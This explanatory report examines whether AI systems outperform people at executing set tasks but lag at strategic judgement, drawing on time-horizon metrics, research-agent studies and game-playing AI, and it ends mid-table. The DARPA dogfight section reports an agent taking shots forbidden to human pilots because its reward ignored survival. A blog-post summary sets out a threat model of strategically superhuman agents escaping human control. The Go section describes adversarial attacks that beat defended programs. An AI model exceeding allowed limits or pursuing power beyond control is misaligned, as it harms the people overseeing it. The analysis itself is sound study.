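# Superhuman execution and strategic judgement in AI systems: the claimed gap and how to test it

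## What the claim says

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now beat skilled people at many tasks that someone else has defined, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, proving a stated theorem or winning a game. Many researchers think these systems are still worse than experts at deciding what to pursue, what to give up and where to use limited resources. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Much of the debate is about research, because the companies that build these models want them to do AI research.

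In this report, execution means carrying out a task whose goal and standard of success someone else has set. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions towards a given goal by weighing their later consequences. Strategic judgement means deciding which goals or problems to pursue, how to divide resources among them, and when to change course or stop.

### One project, six decisions

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a research project that a group of its Claude models had run from start to finish. The company's essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the project. The research question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed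 about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The Claude models closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

A project like this breaks down into at least six decisions.

| Decision | What it means in this project | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Which question? | Supervision of strong models by weak ones, out of all the open problems in AI safety | Strategic judgement |
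| Which method? | A route from the floor towards the ceiling | Planning |
| Which experiment next? | One hypothesis to test before the others | Planning, and strategic judgement where hypotheses compete for resources |
| Writing the code | A program that runs the chosen experiment | Execution |
| Reading the result | Computing the score, then deciding whether to trust it | Execution for the score, strategic judgement for the trust |
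| Stop or go on? | Another round, a different approach, or the end | Strategic judgement |

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the models proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. So the 97% is good evidence about the middle of the table, but no evidence about whether Claude would have picked this problem or a better one.

Researchers call strategic judgement in their own work "research taste". They often divide it into strategic taste (picking good problems) and tactical taste (picking good experiments once the problem is settled). *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste similarly, as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but its test starts only after the problem has been chosen. Tactical taste overlaps with planning, since both work towards a given goal. It counts as judgement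 because researchers usually have more candidate experiments than they have the computing power to run, and no rule for ranking them.

The Claude models in the project worked as agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. Some scaffolds separate judgement from execution by design. In *Iteris* (2026), a system for computational mathematics, a plan agent selects the next step, and execution agents run numerical experiments or construct proofs without making decisions about the whole project.

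A verifiable task, such as writing code that must pass tests, has a result that somebody can check quickly and reliably. An open-ended task has no fixed method and no automatic check of success. This difference affects training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward, which is far easier when a program can compute the reward. Some explanations of why judgement might lag behind execution start from this difference.

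### Three statements in one

Favaro and Clark write that Claude "can already match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment", but that large gaps persist when it has to choose goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar gap. It sorts the work of the company's agents into six categories defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more in every category in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output, and people still set the company's research priorities. Outside the AI companies, Schaffner and Torgler, in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, expect scientific excellence to depend increasingly on choosing questions and recognising failure, as machines make papers and code abundant. *Can LLMs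 Be CEOs?* (2026) makes the claim about business, citing earlier tests in which models wrote coherent strategies but then struggled to adapt or to respond to competitors.

All of this runs together three statements:

1. AI exceeds people at execution.
2. AI is below people at strategic judgement.
3. Execution and strategic judgement are different abilities, so a system's scores on execution do not predict its scores on judgement.

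Any one of the three statements can be true while the other two are false. If a system beats people at both execution and judgement because a single general ability drives both, only the statement about execution is true. If a weak system trails people at both, and the two scores always rise and fall together across its family of models, only the statement about judgement is true. A third system might be worse than people at execution but better at judgement, like a professor who is bad at laboratory work but gives excellent advice on what to study. If skill at execution doesn't predict the quality of judgement, only the statement that they are different abilities is true.

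A model can beat human experts at execution and lose to them at judgement without the two being different abilities. In an invented example, every model's judgement score is exactly half its execution score, and human experts score 40 on both tests. A model that scores 60 on execution then scores 30 on judgement. It beats the experts on the first test and loses to them on the second, yet its judgement score can be calculated exactly from its execution score. To show that the abilities differ, a researcher has to compare many models and check whether those with higher execution scores also have higher judgement scores, because a single model's results against people cannot settle the question, however wide the gap. Favaro and Clark themselves allow that research taste may be just another capability, one that AI systems fail at for a time and then acquire.

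None of the three is secure as a general statement, even before we settle which people to compare AI systems with. Agents execute some kinds of task much better than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November: its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of the tasks that involved complex code for running models. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave agents follow-up directions for 15 papers from US national laboratories. The scientists who wrote the papers had proposed the directions, but the agents still could not carry them out to a scientist's standard. The causes included too little backtracking and a habit of shrinking the task. Knowing when to backtrack is a matter of judgement on the definition above, so this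 case does not isolate execution.

Whether AI judgement is below people's seems to depend on which half of research taste a test covers. Jaffe and Sherburn found in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human expert attempt on each task with less than half the experimental computing. This is a test of tactical taste, and the claim that AI is below people fails there. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), found a result between these two. Their agents handled the engineering and began with hypotheses that experts thought interesting, but struggled to find a new approach after unfavourable results.

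*Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports a gap in the other direction. It tested language models in zero-sum games and found that models with strong strategic reasoning may still struggle to execute in real time. This gives some support to the idea that execution and strategic judgement are separate abilities. However, the rules of a game fix the goal, so what the paper calls strategic reasoning is closer to planning.

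Whether companies delegate strategic decisions to AI agents is weaker evidence about the agents' judgement than it is often taken to be. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies, which found no sign that any company relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Companies might keep those decisions because the agents make them badly, or because they want a person to be accountable for them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that accountable people should judge which questions matter even if AI outperforms human researchers. A laboratory that took this advice would leave those judgements to people whether its models made them well or badly.

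### What makes a choice strategic

People call almost any decision that seems important "strategic", so the word needs a definition. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) quotes one from the economist Eric Van den Steen, who defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". By this definition, a complete plan is not a strategy because it contains too many choices, and a list of important decisions is not a strategy unless those decisions guide others.

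Van den Steen (2013), in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, builds a model on this idea. A project consists of K choices, each in the hands of a different person, and earns

Π = Σ αₖIₖ + Σ γₖₗIₖₗ

Here Iₖ equals 1 if choice k is right on its own and 0 if it is wrong. Iₖₗ equals 1 if choices k and l fit together and 0 if they clash. The weights α and γ measure how much being right and fitting together matter. Each person learns only about their own choice and how it should fit with some of the others. Without a strategist, then, each decision makes sense on its own but the decisions do not fit together. A strategist can pay to investigate some of the choices and announce a few of them, and other people can then align their choices with those announced. Van den Steen defines how strategic a choice is as the probability that an optimally acting strategist investigates or announces it.

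So "strategic" is a matter of degree. Some of the results also differ from common usage. "Maximize shareholder value" is a poor strategic choice because everyone already expected it and it guides nobody. A decision about what not to do can be very strategic. Irreversibility does not necessarily make a decision more strategic, though it does make having a strategy more valuable. In an example with 1,000 choices that all interact equally, the strategist needs to investigate only six or seven, even when investigation costs nothing.

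Van den Steen's strategist, however, does not decide what counts as earnings. The strategist decides how to allocate resources for investigation, but the final goal comes from outside. On a strict reading of the definitions above, a good part of the job is planning. Gans comes closer to including the setting of goals in *AI as strategist*, a shorter version for managers, where he describes human judgement as "the ability to define goals and weigh trade-offs". In ordinary speech, strategic judgement covers both setting the goal and making the choices that guide all the others. The same person usually does both, so the difference is easy to miss.

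### Two hard cases

A programmer asked to build a payment service has to choose its architecture, meaning its parts and how they exchange data. That choice guides nearly every later choice in the code, even though it looks like execution, or at most planning, because someone else has set the goal. *Teaching Students How to Make Strategic Choices* (2024) offers a further test, which is whether a decision interacts with the organisation's other current decisions, with the choices of outsiders such as customers and rivals, and with decisions far in the future. By that test, choosing an architecture is fairly strategic, because it clearly affects the rest of the project and the years after it, and sometimes outsiders too.

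The choice is verifiable in some respects and open-ended in others. A load test shows in an afternoon whether the service can handle ten thousand payments a minute, but it may take two years to find out whether a new team can add another currency without rewriting half the program.

Anthropic describes levels of work that its staff move through as they gain experience. A new employee might fix a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. The programmer with the payment service is at the middle level. Favaro and Clark say Claude can already work at that level in engineering, where people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

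A harder case is a general whose government orders only that a province be held through the winter. The general's work must involve some strategy even though the government set the final goal. Van den Steen traces the word "strategy" to the decisions that need to be under the authority of the overall commander. The general decides which towns to abandon, how to divide the troops and when to retreat. Each of these decisions is a means to the government's goal, but becomes a goal for some colonel. Van den Steen notes that even Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, appealed to common usage instead of saying which decisions are strategic.

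Checking the general's work is harder still. The winter campaign happens only once, the enemy's choices affect the outcome, and a good decision can still lead to defeat. If the same general plays a war game with fixed rules and a score, and the game is run ten thousand times, the decisions are much the same but the task becomes largely verifiable. A machine that masters the game has shown skill at those decisions under conditions that the real campaign doesn't offer.

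Execution and strategic judgement differ by degree, and where a task falls between them depends on who sets the goal and on who can check the result, and how soon. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in *Strategy Science*, also places strategic tasks on a continuum, from those that language models handle reliably to those that still require human thinking. A task can move along such a scale without any change in the AI system, for instance when somebody writes a scoring rubric for a problem that had none. Most tests of research agents sit towards the execution end because, as Kanke points out, whoever builds the test gives the agent its problem.

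## What "superhuman" means and how far execution has come

Testing the claim that AI exceeds people at execution requires specifying which people, how much time they had, which tools they could use (AI tools included), and whether the comparison is about average or worst-case performance. Researchers call people's measured performance on the same task the human baseline, and the same system can be above one baseline and below another.

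The choice of people to compare a model with matters even within one workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

In Anthropic's project on weak supervision, the Claude models worked about ten times as many hours as the two researchers, assuming the researchers worked full time for their week. The result is therefore little evidence of how the models would compare with the researchers if both worked the same number of hours.

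A baseline of people who use AI goes out of date as the AI improves. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight.

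An average can also hide a serious weakness. Go programs that beat professional players have lost to amateurs who knew how to exploit a blind spot. A programmer who wants a first draft of code may care only about the average, but a company that runs unsupervised agents on its servers has to care about the worst case.

### Better than the best groups

A blog post, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, sets a much higher bar. It describes "strategically superhuman" agents, which outdo even the most capable groups of people, including world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, at "real-world strategic action". The skills include predicting what people and groups will do, persuading them, delegating, and acquiring resources over years while adjusting the plan. The author thinks humanity will have lost control of its future once someone builds such an agent without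 giving it compatible goals or enforcing limits on what it can do. An agent could reach this level while remaining bad at many other things, because it could pay or persuade people to do them.

A reader objected in the comments that this bar moves. If people use AI to make better strategic decisions, the best groups of humans improve too, and an AI agent might never overtake them, however powerful it became. The author agreed and said the bar had always moved. Their example was crowdfunding, which let people coordinate in ways they couldn't before. The author thought the bar could in principle stay ahead of AI, but this wasn't their main hope, because AI agents could use many of the same aids.

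Another reader imagined a small agent on a laptop with very little money. The author replied that it would count as strategically superhuman only if it had the resources to rival the most capable groups. The definition therefore covers power as well as skill. This makes sense for someone worried about losing control, but it is less useful for comparing judgement, where a fair test would give the agent and the people the same budget.

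### How the time horizon works

Claims about progress in execution often rest on the time horizon, a metric METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian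 (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Each model has two fitted parameters, α and β. More capable models have a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model's fit gives α = 6 and β = 0.75, with t in minutes. The chance of success is 50% when the right side equals zero, which happens at log₂ t = α/β = 8. The 50% time horizon is therefore 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. For a one-hour task, the right side is 6 − 0.75 × 5.91 = 1.57, which corresponds to a success rate of 83%. For an eight-hour task, the rate is 34%. The 80% time horizon is only 71 minutes, so the time horizon depends heavily on the success rate we require.

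The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares agents with people new to the project, such as a freelance contractor or a new hire, because its tasks come with little context. An employee who knows the code would often be quicker.

A long horizon doesn't by itself make a model superhuman. METR averages the times of only the human attempts that succeeded, whereas a model at its 50% horizon fails half the time. Running the model again may not solve this, because repeated attempts at a task often end the same way. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at a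 task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

### About a work week

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives the latest horizons. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with roughly threefold between 2019 and 2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months. Models did worse than people on the update's tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

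Progress has been faster than at least one informed forecast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, looks back at her January prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a work week. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on tasks outside the fitted data. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold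 increases on METR's chart.

This criticism matters more for past systems than for current ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially, and their curve nearly matches METR's for the strongest systems. Their warning about the future is more important. Their data, from METR's earlier suite of 228 tasks, stop at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way for longer tasks, such as those that take a person a work week.

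The human times are also uncertain. In the earlier suite, METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. METR reported in January that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much this uncertainty matters. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were much less secure. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a horizon of 40 hours into 17 or 92. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

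Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes the more general objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. A model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as good. I think the trend is solid evidence that models are quickly getting better at well-specified software tasks, but the exact number of hours deserves little trust.

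The trend doesn't measure whether the models outperform people. The clearest evidence on that question comes from problems that experts had already tried and failed to solve.

### Open problems and a broken signature scheme

In 2026 OpenAI published results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) discusses OpenAI's new algorithms for multiplying integers and computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. For an input of size n, the algorithms need very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Most experts had believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication.

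Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on. In November OpenAI also produced a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning an efficient one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

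Claude had a comparable success in cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

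These results meet a demanding standard on two of the four conditions, because they compare AI with the best experts in the field, who had years or decades. The HAWK attack is weaker evidence about what the model can do alone, because a person and an AI produced it together. All of the results are also best cases. Failed attempts usually don't make the news, so nobody can work out a success rate from announcements like these.

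People had also set the problems, an issue that 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, addressed in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. Human mathematicians usually gain both, because years of work on a proof teach them which ideas matter and what to ask next. An AI system can produce a proof without anyone learning this. The objection doesn't diminish what AI has achieved in execution, but it is a good reason not to treat that achievement as evidence of mathematical judgement.

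### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Results on ordinary research work are much less impressive. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the March figure at 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

In September OpenAI had said that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If agents finish only about a third of tasks that take four to eight hours, "can" in that definition doesn't mean "can reliably". Even so, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. In a survey that posed a hypothetical trade, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the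 best coding agents.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses such figures to attack forecasts that extend METR's trend. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. To compare horizons at 80% success, he converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons and gets 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. This is 133 times his central estimate for agents inside OpenAI, which works out at about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google's. When he compares matching models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also finds that the gap is growing, and concludes that the forecasts badly overstate what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

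His choice of 80% makes a large difference. We can show this roughly by drawing METR's logistic curve through the middle of each of OpenAI's two bands (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

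At 50% success, the horizon doubles about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. At 80%, the horizon hardly changes. These figures are only an illustration, because there are only two points to draw a curve from and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But they suggest that Naam's finding of slow progress is mostly about reliability. Even at 50%, the implied horizon is far below a work week.

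Naam lists three objections to his own argument: the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some tasks may be impossible. The first matters because he converted his 26.7-hour figure from the index, and METR did not measure it. The second is hard to assess because Anthropic has published much less data of this kind. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible as stated, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

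OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate understates the improvement. METR could also reply that it never equated its horizon with real work. It warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs, and it found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

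Naam's argument shows that a time horizon of a work week doesn't mean an agent can do a week of unsupervised work in a real company. It doesn't show that the agents are worse than people, because OpenAI's figures have no human baseline. OpenAI estimates how long a task would take a person, but not how often a person given the same instructions would finish it without asking for help. A skilled researcher would surely do better than the agents on complex code for running models, where the agents succeed only a quarter of the time, but the figures don't allow a comparison for tasks in general.

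### Where execution is superhuman

AI execution is superhuman compared with the best experts on some problems in mathematics, algorithms and cryptography. Compared with a professional who is new to the project, it is also superhuman in speed on software tasks well below a model's time horizon. The model usually completes these tasks, and does so several times faster. Both kinds of task have checkable results, which may not be a coincidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks with less checkable results may not have sped up in the same way.

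AI systems are not reliably superhuman at executing ordinary research and office work, even when someone else sets the goal. Hong's six models did worse than Epoch's employees on Epoch's own tasks, and OpenAI's agents fail at most of the longer tasks that researchers give them. Some of those failures may come from poor judgement within the task, such as sticking with a bad approach for too long, and a single success rate does not distinguish these from failures to write working code.

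## Strategy in games with a fixed goal

Games are the strongest counterexample to the idea that AI can execute but not strategise. Years before language models could write useful code, other programs beat world champions at chess and Go, and experts admired their long-term plans. How much we can infer from this about judgement outside games depends on how the programs learned.

### How AlphaZero learned

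AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, was the first program to defeat a world champion at Go. It first trained on human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself, as Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017). In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver reports that AlphaGo Zero needed about five million games to reach a superhuman level. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

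Later in 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability p for each legal move and a value v. The value estimates the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

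Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It follows many possible continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good values so far, or that the search has rarely tried. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new probability π, and the program chooses its move from these. At the end of the game the rules give the result z, and training adjusts the network to reduce

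l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² is the squared error in the predicted result. The sum over moves, indexed by a, pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and c‖θ‖² keeps the network's parameters θ small. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so learning to imitate the search improves the network, and the next search starts from this better network.

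The value estimate lets the program account for consequences beyond the moves it searches. Suppose that in self-play, the side that gave up a knight in a certain kind of position won 50% of games, drew 30% and lost 20%. Counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the expected result is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. If the alternatives are worth less, the search will favour the sacrifice even though it never finds the winning line. Traditional chess engines used evaluation rules handwritten by experts, such as a value for each piece, and compensated for the crudeness of these rules by searching far more positions.

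AlphaZero beat the chess engine Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing six (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler noted that traditional engines "can drift" in positions with no solution they can calculate, and that AlphaZero was at its best in such positions. It sacrificed pieces early for gains that came much later, and Sadler saw a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in its play.

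An early sacrifice can be quite strategic by Van den Steen's definition because it guides many later moves. AlphaZero also decided where to spend its search and which pieces to give up. But winning was its only goal, so most of this is planning. Its games refute the claim that AI can't give up something now for an uncertain advantage later, but they don't test whether AI can choose what to aim for.

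In ordinary play at chess, shogi and Go, the best programs are now far better than any human, and Go professionals practise against KataGo, a free program that learned in much the same way. The harder questions are how well programs do against opponents who look for their weaknesses, how well they do in games that depend on cooperation, and how well language models play games they weren't specifically trained for.

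### Speed or strategy

A program can also win because it is faster or more precise than a person. StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with much of the map hidden. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won all ten of its matches against two professionals, TLO and MaNa. Many observers complained that it had won through superhuman control of its units.

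Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked this complaint against recordings of the matches. In combat, professionals typically peaked at 200–350 actions a minute over five seconds, while AlphaStar peaked at almost 500 or more in every match it won against MaNa. AlphaStar's average in their second match was lower than MaNa's, at 180 actions a minute to his 270, but its fastest bursts came in battle, when every action mattered. MaNa's came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units to little effect. Korzekwa concluded that speed was probably the main reason AlphaStar won, though he found the question harder to settle than many critics had assumed.

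DeepMind then built a more restricted version of AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It was limited to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, and had to view the map through a camera as people do. Playing anonymously online, it reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked players. An AI researcher quoted in Scientific American called it essentially superhuman, which was true compared with a typical player, but it still couldn't beat the very best players, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* points out.

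This version is much better evidence of strategic skill, because it had lost most of its advantage in speed. But it also showed poor judgement of a kind that is rare among people with the same rating. Korzekwa looked at games that players believed they had played against it and found that it sometimes trapped itself behind its own buildings or kept using tactics that were failing.

Vinyals and colleagues also varied the limit on actions during training. Much lower limits made the agent worse, but so did higher ones. They suggest that a faster agent may have spent its training refining its control of units instead of learning varied strategies. If so, an advantage in execution can hold back strategy, because the agent learns the easier way to win first.

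In the AlphaDogfight trial of August 2020, run by the US military research agency DARPA, an AI agent from Heron Systems fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) gives the score as 15–0, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes five bouts, all won by the AI. The agent had learned by itself to fire while the two aircraft were racing towards each other, and it often took this shot, which pilots are not allowed to take in training.

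Much of the agent's advantage was mechanical. Aviation Week's *DARPA* notes that the agent had perfect information about both aircraft and only had to keep a narrow cone pointed at its opponent, without deciding when to fire. The two sides also had somewhat different goals, as the banned shots show. The ban prevents collisions, and the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* adds that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. The simulator rewarded the agent for hitting its opponent, whereas the pilot's habits came from a job in which he also had to survive. The trial is good evidence of superhuman flying in a simulator, but weak evidence of better judgement about how to fight.

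### Strategy that depends on other people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players can rarely win without allies, and nothing forces them to keep a promise. Cicero, an AI system that Meta presented in 2022, played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, chose a plan, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan.

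In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that finds an ideal strategy will, on average, do at least as well as any opponent. That guarantee doesn't hold in Diplomacy. Copies of a program that have only played each other may settle on customs that no human ally shares, so agents need training on human data to cooperate with people, as Scharre notes. Cicero was trained on records of human games. Its result shows that AI can form strategies around people's intentions at the level of a strong player, if not a champion.

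### Superhuman on average and beatable anyway

The amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs exploited a weakness that researchers had found with another program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to defeat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

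The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy by studying its games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

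*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and found that new attackers beat all of them. The first was the work of KataGo's developer, who had already added hand-built examples of the ring to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to check whether the old type caused the weakness.

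| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built examples, December 2023 | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-built examples, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack by a newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack by the final round's attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
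| Vision transformer | Ring attack adapted to the new program | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did help. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and defending against any one known attack took little compute. But the defended programs did not learn the general idea, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

KataGo plays at a superhuman level on average, but at its worst it plays below amateur level, and more search reduces this problem without removing it. The test was harsh in one respect, since the attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked while it stayed fixed. A professional who lost a large group this way would watch for the trick in the next game. Failing to adapt like this matters for strategy because rivals in business or war also look for weaknesses and use them again, so a high win rate against ordinary opponents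 is a poor guide to how a system would do against such rivals.

### Language models at a war game

AlphaZero and KataGo each trained on the game they played. STAR, a benchmark that *Beyond Scaling* introduced in March 2026, tests general language models instead. Two models command identical armies on a hexagonal grid with varied terrain, and each sees only the enemy units that its own units can see. In one mode, the models take turns and have no time limit. In the other, the game runs in real time, so a model isn't moving its troops while it thinks. Each model played every other model in its mode, with 14 models in the turn-based mode and 18 in the real-time mode.

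| Model | Win rate, turn-based | Win rate, real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |
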